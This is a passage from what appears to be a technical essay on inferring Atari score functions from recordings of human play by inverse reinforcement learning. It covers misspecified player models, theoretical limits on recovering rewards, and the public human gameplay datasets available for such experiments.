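Under Skalse and colleagues' general criterion, ambiguity is harmless for a purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Finding the best policy for the same game, with the same discount factor, meets this criterion. The reward functions in both rows of the table lead an agent to shoot and collect.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that the rescaled logarithm of a perfect clone's output, (1/β) log P(a | s), is a valid reward function for the recordings. Setting every v(s) to zero in the formula of Cao and colleagues gives this function. As long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay fixed, this reward also gives the true difference in return between any two policies. In the two-decision game with β = 0.1, it assigns about −3.1 to shooting, −13.1 to waiting,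 −0.5 to collecting and −30.5 to skipping. These values don't look like scores, but the gap between the best game and the worst is the correct 40. An agent that maximises total reward shoots and collects every time, while the recorded player shoots only 73% of the time and collects only 95% of the time.

So one of jacob_cannell's two predictions could be true without the other. An agent could outplay both the people it learned from and their clone, and match an agent trained on the real score, using a reward function that contains no point values. Not knowing β wouldn't prevent this either, because rescaling all rewards doesn't change the best policy. But the result does depend on the player model being correct.

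An equivalent reward is not enough to determine the score rule. Working out how many points an invader is worth also requires the right potential and the right scale, and recordings of one player in one game determine neither. A reward comparison that ignores shaping, like the distance of Gleave and colleagues, would rate the second row of the table as a perfect match. That is reasonable when the aim is good play, but it is misleading for recovering the score function.

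Knowing the score function only up to potential shaping is also not enough when the discount factor changes, because γ appears in the shaping formula. A potential that cancels out for a player with γ = 0.99 generally doesn't cancel out for an agent trained with γ = 0.9.

Changed dynamics can be worse. Suppose that in a new version of the two-decision game, waiting in A leaves the player in A. An agent maximizing the true score shoots, moves to B and finishes with 40. An agent maximizing the inferred function in the second row of the table receives 20 every time it waits, so it waits forever and never scores. The 20 was early credit for reaching B, but the inferred function gives it for waiting.

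A reward function that gave the 20 for arriving in B would still lead to the right policy after this change, because waiting would no longer lead to B and would earn nothing. The theorem of Ng and colleagues covers this case, since shaping that depends on the actual next state leaves the best policies unchanged under any dynamics. In the original game, though, waiting and arriving in B always happen together, so its recordings can't show which of the two earns the 20.

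## Theory: what players' mistakes do to the inference

The results so far assume that the researcher knows how the player turns goals into moves. Nobody knows that about a real person, so the assumed player model will be wrong somewhere, which researchers call misspecification. Random slips cause little trouble, because the Boltzmann model already allows for them. But a mistake that the player makes every time looks like a preference, and a longer recording makes it look even more like one.

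### A target the player underrates

Suppose a game keeps offering a choice between two targets. The safe target is worth 10 points and the player always hits it. The hard target is worth 100 points and the player hits it 30% of the time, so an attempt earns 30 points on average. But the player believes the chance is 5%, so an attempt seems worth 5 points.

A Boltzmann-rational player with β = 0.2 then takes the safe target 73% of the time:

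P(safe) = exp(0.2 × 10) / [exp(0.2 × 10) + exp(0.2 × 5)] ≈ 0.73

An observer who knows β and the value of the safe target can correctly infer a difference of 5 points from the 73%. If the observer then wrongly assumes that the player knows the true odds, the hard target's value x has to satisfy 10 − 0.3x = 5, which gives an x of about 17.

Recording more play doesn't correct the estimate, which stays centred on 17 while its standard error falls from about 3.8 points after 100 choices to about 0.4 after 10,000. A player who knew the true odds would also make mistakes, taking the safe target about 1.8% of the time. But the observer's model predicts how often those mistakes happen, so counting them gives an increasingly accurate estimate of the true value.

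An IRL agent trained on the inferred values always takes the safe target and averages 10 points per choice. The player averages 15.4 because they choose the hard target 27% of the time, and a clone that copies the player's frequencies gets the same average. The IRL agent does worse than both, which is the opposite of what jacob_cannell predicted.

A real player might not keep such a belief. In 100 choices the player tries the hard target about 27 times and hits it about eight times, when a 5% chance would give only one or two hits. If the player learned from this and began to favour the hard target, an observer whose model allowed for learning could notice the change. Players are more likely to keep wrong beliefs about things they rarely try.

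Recording a second version of the game, which could resolve the ambiguities of the previous section, reveals only some of the player's mistakes. Suppose the true odds in the new version are 60%. If the player still believes they are 5%, the observer infers a value of 8 points. This conflicts with the earlier 17, so the observer can tell that an assumption is wrong. But if the player always believes the odds are one sixth of what they really are, every version gives 17 and the observer can't detect the mistake.

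### Why good predictions don't expose the error

The observer's mistaken account predicts the player's choices exactly. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans have argued that this is a general danger in IRL, because a method that learns only to predict actions has no direct check on what it infers about goals. Long plans make the problem worse. In one of their examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly, and a theory with the right goal but a slightly wrong account of the plan may predict fewer of them correctly. The same problem arises when a player manoeuvres for 99 steps to line up one valuable shot.

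Their simulation of procrastination also suggests a remedy. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that she cares about, and she leaves it until the last day. After six days, an IRL model that allowed only for random errors assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. Another model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs so much weight that people keep postponing things they want to do. It never assigned a high probability to that conclusion. Including the right bias as a possibility was enough to prevent the false certainty, but the modeler had to think of that bias first.

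### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the player model still leave a usable reward function when data are unlimited. To meet their weaker standard, the inferred reward must have the same best policies as the true reward. To meet the stricter one, it must rank all policies in the same order.

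The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard as long as the player gives every action some probability and takes the best action most often. The player's other choices can follow any pattern. The hard-target player fails this condition because they take the worse action most often.

In this example, the condition fails when the player believes the odds are below 10%, the level at which the two targets look equally good. A player who believes the odds are 15% also underrates the hard target, but still takes it 73% of the time. The observer infers that the hard target is worth 50 points, half its true value. An agent trained on that value still takes the hard target every time and averages the full 30 points.

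By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model can have the wrong value of β but no other error. Suppose the game adds a third target, worth 40 points, that nobody misses. The player who believes 5% now takes the third target almost every time, and so does an agent trained on the inferred reward. But the inferred reward still ranks the safe target above the hard one, so the agent will choose wrongly if a new version removes the third target.

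A model that assumes flawless play, like the one in Ng and Russell's original formulation, tolerates no misspecification by either standard. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. The hard-target player is a case of wrong dynamics, because the player plans with different odds from those the observer assumes.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can distort the inferred scores as much. In the earlier *Space Invaders* choice, a player with γ = 0.7 prefers the near 5-point invader to the distant 30-point one. An observer who knows β and the value of the near invader, but assumes γ = 0.99, infers that the distant one is worth about 4.4 points instead of 30.

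Skalse and Abate qualify these negative results. Their standards require exact agreement, and they expect a slightly wrong discount factor would usually give similar policies. The results also might not hold if the researcher knows the reward function has a restricted form. For example, if only one transition in the game earns points, the discount factor has no effect on which policy is best. This is encouraging for Atari games because their scoring is sparse, but most of them reward many events, and the player has to choose between them.

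### How quickly small errors grow

Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even very mild misspecification of the player model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a similar negative result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, then argue that it rarely matters. They measure the player model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's action probabilities are exactly right and grows as its predictions get worse. They show that, for any set of recordings, there could be a player whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state but whose reward function is far from the inferred one.

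The construction is artificial because this player matches the model except for sharp spikes of probability at exactly the actions that happen to be in the recordings. In the paper's worked example, the spike multiplies the probability density around a recorded action by a billion. The theorem also requires continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. ALE's 18 actions are discrete, so the theorem doesn't cover Atari.

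Their positive result assumes, roughly, that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive. Under that assumption, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average KL divergence. In the hard-target example, too, the inferred value gets closer to the true one as the player's belief becomes more accurate. The observer infers 67 points if the player believes 20%, 83 points at 25%, and 97 points at 29%. The value inferred at 5% was so inaccurate because the player's belief was.

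Hong and colleagues assume that perfect data and a correct player model would identify a unique reward, but recordings of one player in one Atari game generally don't identify one. Their bound for players with wrong beliefs about the dynamics is also too loose to be useful for long games. With 18 actions, γ = 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, the bound on the divergence is 180,000 for a belief error as large as the hard-target player's, while the divergence for a model in which the player presses buttons at random can never exceed 2.9.

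Their experiments are better evidence. They simulated players who underestimated the randomness of a grid world or cared too much about nearby rewards, and the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the player model improved. They then recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-perfect play misplaced the goal, and the error fell as the researchers mixed more of the real human behaviour into the assumed model. However, the only unknown in the reward was the pad's horizontal position. An Atari score function involves many possible events, each with its own value, so there are more ways to explain a mistake as a preference.

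### Christiano's objection and the reply

Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano in the 2015 thread) expected existing IRL methods to converge on the human's most likely moves when recordings are unlimited and the class of possible reward functions is rich.

Such a class includes a reward for acting like the human, which might give 1 point whenever the latest move matches what a typical player would have done. This reward fits all of the player's moves, including the mistakes. Under a reward that describes the player's real goals, each mistake has to be explained as a slip, which makes the fit slightly worse. Restricting the reward to what is visible on the screen wouldn't necessarily exclude the reward for acting like the human, because the last four frames reveal much of what the player just did.

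For the Boltzmann model, the argument holds exactly. Skalse and Abate note that for any player who gives every action some probability, there is a reward function that fits their play perfectly. The best policy under that reward always takes the player's most common action in each state. IRL therefore removes slips, and in the two-decision game that policy earns 40 points, against about 36 for a clone. But IRL also amplifies systematic mistakes, so in the hard-target game the policy does worse than the clone.

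Christiano suggested that a learner could handle players' mistakes in Atari by strongly favoring simple reward functions. If a move made sense only under an artificial reward, the learner could infer that it was probably a mistake. But the learner would then have to give the recordings little total weight, which he called very delicate.

Suppose the observer tests the true score function, assuming that β = 0.2 and that the player has correct beliefs. The observer then expects the player to choose the safe target 1.8% of the time, but the player chooses it 73% of the time. This mismatch lengthens the description of the data by about 3.4 bits per choice. If the reward for acting like the human takes 10,000 more bits to write down than the score function, it becomes the better explanation after about 2,900 choices. Giving each choice a hundredth of its normal weight delays this to about 290,000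 choices. Only a cap on the total weight of the data prevents it, and a cap also limits what the observer can learn from more play.

jacob_cannell at first replied that the training data would matter far more than any preference for simple explanations. Christiano agreed, and said that this was the problem. When jacob_cannell wrote out the equations, he saw part of it for himself: a player's beliefs about the world and the player's rewards multiply, so one can stand in for the other. In the hard-target game, 5% of 100 points and 30% of 17 points are the same 5.

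He then proposed training the model of the world first, including on material in which nobody acts, and limiting its size to roughly the capacity of the human brain. He would learn the reward afterwards, so it could no longer absorb facts about the world. He still expected the score to be easy to learn.

This revision solves only one of the two problems. A world model trained on the game learns that the chance of hitting the hard target is 30%. If the method assumes that the player knows this too, it still infers 17 points. It can infer 100 only if the world model contains the player's error, which nothing in the first stage of training would teach it.

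A short score rule helps rule out a reward for acting like the human, since a list of events and points takes far less space than a description of everything a person might do. It doesn't help rule out a wrong list of the same length. The wrong rule "hard target, 17 points" is as short as the correct rule "hard target, 100 points", and it gives a simpler explanation overall because the correct rule also needs the assumption that the player believes the figure is 5%. On this evidence, Christiano was right about unrestricted methods, and jacob_cannell was right that the score's simplicity is an advantage, though mainly for finding which events matter.

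In a separate essay on goal inference, Christiano called the model of human error "the main affair". A perfectly accurate model of a person lets a program imitate that person but not outperform them. To do better, the program needs a way to identify which parts of the person's behaviour to discard. But he allowed that the problem is solvable in narrow domains, where people act roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. Atari games are among the narrowest domains with human players, so his argument doesn't rule out the experiment succeeding.

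### Goals, biases and simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner couldn't infer a player's goals and errors together by choosing the simplest explanation. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and false beliefs.

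Their basic theorem is that any reward function can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour anyway. All five of these explanations predict that the player takes the safe target 73% of the time:

| Reward function | Planner |
| --- | --- |
| Safe target 10, hard target 100 | Believes the odds are 5% and prefers more reward |
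| Safe target 10, hard target 17 | Knows the odds and prefers more reward |
| Safe target −10, hard target −100 | Believes the odds are 5% and prefers less reward |
| 5 for aiming at the safe target, nothing for hits | Prefers more reward but considers only the current move |
| Zero for everything | Takes the safe target 73% of the time regardless |

Observing the player in more games doesn't settle the matter, because a planner can specify what to do in each of them.

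The usual answer to such a theorem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function together. Any such pair generates the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The last two rows of the table are close to that minimum because they add little more than a few instructions to the behaviour. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function takes a short instruction, so the third row is about as simple as the first. A learner that relied on simplicity alone could therefore infer that the player was trying to lose points.

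The paper conjectures, but doesn't prove, that the true explanation is more complicated than these. Its reasons are that human biases take a lot of information to specify, that people disagree about what counts as a bias, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate biases from goals. This is the weaker half of the argument. The true goals and biases did produce the behaviour, so they might also be its shortest description, however long that is. Much the same reasoning would suggest that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the initial state of the universe, because there is a degenerate explanation there too, in which the laws do nothing and the initial state records all events. Few people doubt physics for that reason.

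The researcher in an Atari experiment doesn't have to rely on simplicity alone. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about goals or rationality that it can't derive from behaviour, and they hope that a few will be enough. Here it is easy to justify assuming that the players are trying to score and that points come from events in the game. These two assumptions eliminate the last three rows of the table but don't separate the first two, because a 17-point target and a 100-point target are both ordinary. To tell those two apart, the researcher needs to know something about what players believe.

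### Learning the player's biases

A researcher can learn what mistakes people make by watching them pursue goals the researcher already knows. Rohin Shah described one attempt in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. In the 2019 paper *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan trained a neural network to act as the planner. The network receives a small grid world and a reward function, and outputs the moves a biased player would make.

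Training the planner and the reward function together, with no further assumptions, failed, as the theorem would suggest. Together they reproduced the behaviour, but an agent that pursued the learned reward earned about zero on average, no better than one that pursued a randomly chosen reward.

Shah and his colleagues then tried two assumptions, both of which require that the player plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one version, the researchers know the true reward in half the tasks. They train the network on those tasks to learn the player's biases, then freeze it and infer the rewards in the rest. In the other version, the researchers know none of the rewards but assume that the player is close to optimal. They first train the network to plan perfectly, then train it to fit the player's behaviour. Because the network starts near perfect planning, it is unlikely to end up at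 the reversed planner. Filan objected that the strength of this assumption depends on details such as how long training lasts, and Shah agreed that penalising departures from the perfect planner might have been better.

On simulated players with known biases, both versions did better on average than methods that assumed flawless or Boltzmann-rational play. However, the neural planner was imperfect, which greatly reduced performance. Planning in a small grid is also far easier than planning in an Atari game, so the result supports the idea more than the particular method.

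The version with known rewards suits Atari well, because the researcher can reveal the scores of some games and withhold others. In the hard-target game, somebody who knows that the target is worth 100 can infer from the 73% that the player believes the odds of hitting it are 5%. It is harder to apply this to the next game. Suppose its hard target has true odds of 60%. A player who always believes 5% would still believe 5%, but a player who always believes one sixth of the truth would believe 10%, which changes the inferred value by a factor of two. Both rules fit the first game. Shah acknowledged that he couldn't define "the same planner" formally and was relying on the network's tendency to learn simple rules. Recordings from many games with known scores would narrow the choice of rules.

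He also came to think better of the Boltzmann model. It gives every action some probability and favours better actions, which he considered the most important properties of a player model. But he still expected it to treat a systematic mistake as something the player wanted.

### Allowing for mistakes without a model of them

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) avoids modelling how players err. The researcher sets only a limit on how far each player's average return could be below the best possible. The method then keeps every reward function under which all players are within their limits, so it produces a set of possible answers rather than a single estimate.

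In the hard-target game, the player averages 14.6 points per choice less than the best policy. If the researcher uses this figure as an upper bound on the player's average loss, and the safe target is worth 10, the hard target could be worth anything from 0 to 100. This range is wide but includes the correct value, whereas the Boltzmann estimate of 17 was wrong.

Another player knows the true odds and takes the hard target 98% of the time, falling about 0.4 points short of the best policy. If the researcher also states this shortfall as a bound, the range shrinks to between 32 and 100. The value of 17 is no longer possible, because it would make the new player's mistake much larger than the bound allows.

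Kim and colleagues prove that, as long as the stated bounds are correct, adding players never enlarges the set of possible reward functions and never removes the true one. If some mixture of the players' behaviour comes close to the best policy, every reward function left in the set makes that policy nearly optimal. They prove a similar result when no player is close to optimal, provided that the players' mistakes differ enough that, for each seriously wrong reward function, at least one player's bound rules it out. They also construct cases in which a Boltzmann-style method and a ranking-based method both keep a fixed error while the set shrinks toward the right reward functions.

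The main obstacle is setting the bound on how far a player falls short of the best policy. If the researcher sets it at 5 points for the first player, the method limits the hard target to at most 56 points and excludes the true value. In an Atari experiment the score is hidden, so the researcher would have to say how many points a player is losing without knowing what earns points. A cautious bound avoids excluding the true value but leaves more rewards in the set, including a constant reward that makes every policy equally good. The guarantees also concern which policies are best, so even a small set can contain shaped versions of the score that assign the wrong points to individual events.

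## Observation: what recordings of human players contain

How much players' mistakes distort an inferred score depends on which mistakes they make. At least four collections of human Atari play are public. Their makers wanted examples for programs to imitate or data on how people experience difficulty, and none designed a collection to test whether a hidden score could be recovered. The conditions of play therefore vary a lot, and they matter as much for inferring a score as the number of hours recorded.

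### Four public datasets

Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) collected about 45 hours of play from online volunteers for *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset*. Digital Trends reports that the players came from Reddit and lists the five games: *Q\*bert*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Space Invaders*, *Video Pinball* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Progress bars compared each player with the best human and with DQN, which gave people a reason to try to score points. The researchers removed recordings of games that ended with a score of zero.

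*Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) recorded only four people, all amateurs who knew the games, but covered 20 games in 117 hours. Most trials lasted 15 minutes and were followed by at least as long a rest. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key. If the player held a key down, the game ran at 20 frames a second, a third of normal speed. The paper's main text doesn't give the players' instructions or mention any payment for points.

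Because of the slower speed, this dataset is smaller than its recording time suggests. It contains 7.9 million actions, one per frame, or about 37 hours of play at 60 frames a second. The 45 hours of the Atari Grand Challenge contain about 9.7 million frames, from a quarter as many games.

*CrowdPlay* (Gerstgrasser, Trivedi and Parkes, 2022) describes a system for collecting play through web browsers. The dataset contains over 300 hours of play, according to the project's online documentation (Farama Foundation, *The CrowdPlay Atari Dataset*). It includes games between two people, games between a person and a program, and games in which researchers asked players to behave in a specific way. Some players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The system can show players their estimated payment as they play (Farama Foundation, *CrowdPlay Features*)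 and has an option for bonus payments (Farama Foundation, *Environment Configuration*). A researcher would have to check which of these options applied to a given recording.

*Atari Games Challenge* (Jarma Montoya, Manca and colleagues, 2026), the newest and smallest collection, recorded 19 students who had never played *Boxing*, *Word Zapper* or *Turmoil*. After a tutorial, each student played all three games for two minutes at each of three difficulty levels, for a total of about 5.7 hours across all students. Each student received a drink voucher, with no stated link to score.

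| Dataset | Size | Players | Incentives and tasks | Speed | Records besides the screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurin and colleagues | 45 hours, 5 games | Online volunteers of mixed skill | Progress bars against the best human and DQN | Normal | Actions, score |
| Zhang and colleagues | 117 hours (37 at normal speed), 20 games | 4 amateurs who knew the games | 15-minute trials, plus one long high-score attempt per game | Pauses at each frame; at most 20 frames a second | Actions, rewards, gaze, decision times |
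| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Over 300 hours; games include *Space Invaders* | Mechanical Turk workers and others | Some players had a set behaviour to follow; bonuses possible | Real time in the sample set-up | Actions, score, console memory, assigned task |
| Jarma Montoya and colleagues | About 6 hours, 3 games | 19 students new to the games | Drink voucher | Normal | Console memory, brain activity, gaze, surveys, spoken recollections |

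The 2026 dataset is small, but it has two features that the theory requires. One is that the dynamics change while the scoring stays fixed, which can resolve ambiguities that a single game leaves. In *Boxing*, for example, a long jab scores 1 point and a close punch scores 2, but the difficulty setting changes how fast the player or the rival moves.

The other is evidence about what players believed. The students watched videos of their own games and then described what they remembered, especially moments when they had been confused or the game had not gone as they expected. In the hard-target example, an observer who heard a remark like "I thought I'd never hit that one" would have learned that the player had misjudged the odds.

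CrowdPlay's recordings would allow a version of the extension jacob_cannell proposed, in which people play under an extra constraint. In some of the *Space Invaders* recordings, players were told to follow a behaviour labelled "insideout", and Farama Foundation's *Using the CrowdPlay Dataset Engine* explains how to select these recordings. A researcher could infer one reward function from them and another from ordinary games, then check whether the difference matches the instruction.

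The same page has a sample program that trains only on *Space Invaders* games with at least 50 points. This filter is reasonable for teaching a program to play, but it would compromise a test of score inference because it uses the score that the test is supposed to infer. Removing zero-score games has the same flaw, though it is milder. Console memory also needs care because it contains the score.

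### Were the players trying to score?

The best evidence comes from *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy et al., 2017), an experiment that paid players partly for the points they scored. It recruited people on Mechanical Turk and gave each of them one game they had never played. *Frostbite* had 71 players, *Amidar* and *Stargunner* had 19 each, and *Venture* had 18. Each player earned $2 for playing at least 15 minutes and up to $2 more depending on their cumulative score. The instructions named the keys and told players to work out how the game worked so they could play well.

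People beat random play within the first minute. In three of the four games, players reached the level of DeepMind's professional games tester within the 15 minutes, and in *Amidar* they were well on their way. For comparison, the researchers used a later version of DQN that had trained for 46 hours of play, and people passed its score within a few minutes in every game. In *Frostbite* and *Venture* they also passed its final score after 920 hours. (The researchers had picked these two games because people do better at them than the program, and the other two because the program does better.)

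The curves make the players look somewhat better than they were, because each point shows the highest score a person had reached so far, so a curve can't fall after a bad game. But a rise this fast would be odd if people had not cared about points. I think it is good evidence that most of them were trying to score, or at least pursuing something that also earns points.

After ten minutes of *Frostbite*, a player has different beliefs about what the objects do than they had in the first minute. This is evidence against treating a recording as the work of one fixed policy. An IRL method that pools the whole session would estimate a single set of Q-values that doesn't match the player's at any point in the session.

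### What people bring to a new game

A beginner's first moves depend on guesses. *Frostbite* has fish, birds, crabs, clams, ice floes and an igloo, and a new player might assume that fish are food and igloos are shelter. If such assumptions drive early play, the recording partly reflects what the player thought would earn points.

Tsividis and colleagues tested this by blurring the animals so that players couldn't tell which was which. The 63 people who played the blurred version averaged 417 points in their first game, against 356 for the 71 who played the normal one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers point out that a bird could be prey or an attacker, so recognising it hardly helps. In *Frostbite*, birds push the player, which knowledge of real birds would not suggest.

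I read this as weak evidence that prior knowledge of particular objects matters little. The 95% confidence intervals are 167 to 545 points for normal play and 216 to 618 for blurred play, so there could still be a fairly large effect. The water, floes and igloo also stayed recognisable when blurred.

In a better-known experiment, reported in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues removed more information. They redrew a simple game of their own to mask different kinds of visual information, and in some versions the time people needed to finish rose from about 2 minutes to over 20. General expectations mattered most, such as that distinct objects are important and that things that look alike behave alike. The two results are compatible, since a blurred fish is still a visible object that moves and can be touched.

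General expectations of this kind probably help the inference. People tend to try out objects, and Atari games tend to award points for interacting with them. A method that also assumed points come from objects would have far fewer candidate events to consider.

Two more groups of 72 people received information before playing *Frostbite*. Those who read the original manual averaged 1,848 points in their first game. Those who watched one 86-second recording of someone else's game, which was better than 79% of the games collected, averaged 1,144. Without help, people needed about five minutes of play to do as well.

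The second group did something close to what a program would do in the proposed IRL experiment. They watched a short recording without seeing the player's button presses, and then played much better. They may have copied useful moves, learned how the floes work, or noticed which events raised the on-screen score, if the video showed it. Tsividis and colleagues argue against simple copying because reading the manual also helped, but the manual's readers were different people with different information. Asking the viewers what each event was worth would have shown whether they had learned the scoring.

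### The human baseline and the records

In Atari research, "human level" usually means the average score of one professional tester. According to Tsividis and colleagues, the tester practised each game for two hours, and DeepMind then averaged the scores from about 20 further games. Similar averages are still in use. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025), for example, lists an average human score of 27.9 for *Breakout*.

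People can do far better. Zhang and colleagues compare the tester with their own four players and with the records kept by Twin Galaxies, an organisation that verifies video game scores:

| Game | Tester, average | Atari-HEAD, 15-minute average | Atari-HEAD, up to two hours | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Breakout* | 31.8 | 439.7 | 864 | 864 |
| *Freeway* | 29.6 | 31.1 | 33 | 34 |
| *Frostbite* | 4,335 | 31,731.5 | 453,880 | 418,340 |
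| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,367 | 38,715 | 270,400 | 400,000 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,652 | 3,527 | 49,340 | 110,000 |

The newcomers who reached "expert" level in *Frostbite* scored about 1% of the record. Part of this gap comes from playing time. In *Space Invaders*, the two-hour attempt lasted eight times as long as an ordinary trial and scored 14 times the average. Speed probably explains another part, because four amateurs playing slowed-down games matched or beat the record in 8 of the 20 games. Different people played under different conditions, so the comparison isn't controlled. But it suggests that much of the shortfall in ordinary human play comes from limited speed and short sessions, so a low score is poor evidence that a player wanted something other than points.

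The level of play also determines which parts of the score function appear in the recording. In *Breakout* the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and the higher rows are worth more. A person who averages 32 points rarely hits the top rows, so the recordings show little about what those rows are worth. Someone who scores 440 has cleared roughly the whole wall.

### Where play departs from score-seeking

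Of players' other goals, staying alive is the hardest to separate from scoring, because a player with no lives left can't earn more points. How much a life matters depends on the experiment. The bonus in *Human Learning in Atari* counted cumulative score, so a player who ran out of lives lost only their progress in that game and could start again. When players have a single attempt at a high score, running out of lives ends the attempt. Jarma Montoya and colleagues judged *Turmoil* players by score divided by (deaths + 1), partly because the harder settings send more aliens to shoot, which inflates the raw score. A student who judged their own play that way would take fewer risks than one who counted only points.

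When the safe move also scores, a recording doesn't show whether the player was trying to score or just to survive. Players' choices reveal more about the score rule when survival and scoring conflict, as they can in *Turmoil*. The player's ship sits in the centre of the screen and shoots along rails. Sometimes a prize appears on a rail, and to get it the ship has to leave the centre and can't shoot back while it is away. If the player waits too long, the prize turns into an alien. People who keep going for the prize must expect something from it that outweighs the danger, although the first time they may just be curious.

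Some players want to reach the next level or finish the game. Speedrunners, who try to finish as fast as possible, are the clearest example, and they skip points that take time to collect. An observer who assumed they were playing for score would infer that the skipped objects are worth little. There is only indirect evidence that the volunteers and students in the Atari datasets played for progress. After each trial, Jarma Montoya and colleagues asked about immersion, mastery and challenge, all of which a person can enjoy without caring about points. Playing for progress hides part of the score rule without revealing anything about it, so it would help to ask players whether they do this or instruct them not to.

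Slow reactions are easier to measure. Zhang and colleagues put the delay between seeing and acting at 250 to 300 milliseconds. In their *Breakout* example, the player reacts 287 milliseconds after they need to move left, which is 17 frames at 60 frames a second. The recording therefore pairs "left" with a picture in which the ball has already got past the paddle. An IRL method that assumes the player chose "left" in response to that picture will infer strange preferences. Players also miss things entirely. In *Freeway*, one player was watching a red car when a pink one hit the chicken they were steering.

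Pausing the game was meant to fix this, and Zhang and colleagues write that it matches every action to its frame. Their totals suggest that it only partly worked. They recorded 7.9 million actions in 117 hours, or 18.8 a second. That is close to the maximum of 20, so the game must have been running continuously most of the time while players held a key down. At that speed, a reaction time of 250 to 300 milliseconds still spans five or six frames. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses six of the games, more cautiously says that the slow mode mitigates the mismatch.

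Players' delays vary, so a researcher cannot correct for them exactly by shifting every action back by a fixed amount. In the dataset, one *Frostbite* decision took 217 milliseconds and a more complicated one took 1,158. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people take longer over states that could bring a large reward or penalty, and that players of demanding games look mostly at things connected with reward. If so, decision times and gaze could indicate which events score even where the button presses are ambiguous.

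### What beginners reveal

Exploration and learning may be the most useful things in a recording, though a method that assumes a fixed, informed player would treat them as noise. A beginner in *Frostbite* touches a bird, gets pushed back, and avoids birds from then on. The same beginner lands on an ice floe, sees the score go up, and starts looking for more floes. The change in behaviour right after each event is evidence of the score rule. An expert's recording lacks these changes because the expert learned all this before the recording began.

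Beginners also make moves that experts almost never make. If an expert and a beginner are both Boltzmann-rational, with β = 0.1 and β = 0.01 respectively, the expert practically never chooses a move worth 200 points less than the alternative, while the beginner chooses it about once in eight visits to the state. After watching 100 of the beginner's visits, an observer who knows β can estimate the 200-point difference with a standard error of about 31 points. From 100 of the expert's visits, the observer can learn only that the move is bad.

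Expert recordings are better for close decisions, such as telling a 5-point event from a 10-point one. If two moves differ by 5 points, 100 choices by the expert give an estimate of the difference with a standard error of about 2 points, compared with about 20 points for 100 choices by the beginner. Beginners' recordings are better for finding out how bad the bad moves are.

Real beginners, however, know less about the game than experts, in addition to playing more noisily. They touch the bird because they don't know what it does, and a method without a model of learning would infer a mild preference for touching it from the first few touches. The benefit depends on letting the player's beliefs change during the recording, which the standard player models don't do.

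Kurin and colleagues suggest that data from weak players may be useful, but they didn't test this. Excluding the zero-score games probably removed some of the beginners' experiments from their dataset, but P.'s benchmark would keep them.

### Footage without button presses

Online video contains far more gameplay than any research dataset, but most of it doesn't include the player's inputs. *NitroGen* (2026), a project that trains game-playing programs on such video, therefore searches for recordings that display the controller on screen. Speedrunners were the main early users of this display, and other players have since adopted it. The project collected 71,000 hours of video across more than 1,000 games and matched the footage against about 300 pictures of common controllers.

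Missing button presses matter less for Atari than they might seem to. The formulas for inferring Q-values need the probability of each action in each state, and a video shows only the sequence of states. But a researcher who can reconstruct the state can run the emulator, try all 18 actions and see which of them produce the next frame. Often several will, for instance when the cannon is already against the edge of the screen and "left" does the same as doing nothing. If the game is deterministic, and these actions earn the same points and lead to identical states, not just identical frames, then they have the same Q-value. Not knowing which one the player pressed then hides nothing about how they valued the outcomes.

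Reconstructing the state is harder, because a picture doesn't show everything in the console's memory and two situations that look alike may develop differently. The researcher also has to guess the player's goal. A dataset can include the instructions and the bonus, but a stranger's video might show an attempt at a record, a speedrun or someone messing about.

Atari footage would also need its score digits masked so that a model can't read the score from the screen. *NitroGen* hides the displayed controller during training for a similar reason.

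## Experiment: inferring reward from demonstrations alone

Recordings of people playing Atari have been public since 2017, yet most experiments that infer an Atari reward from demonstrations use a trained program as the player. The program learns to play from the game's real score, and the inference method then receives the program's moves without the score. The program reacts quickly and is trained only to score points, so these experiments leave out most of the difficulties of human play. They test whether the methods work at all when the input is thousands of pixels and the data are a few recorded games.

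### Adversarial IRL

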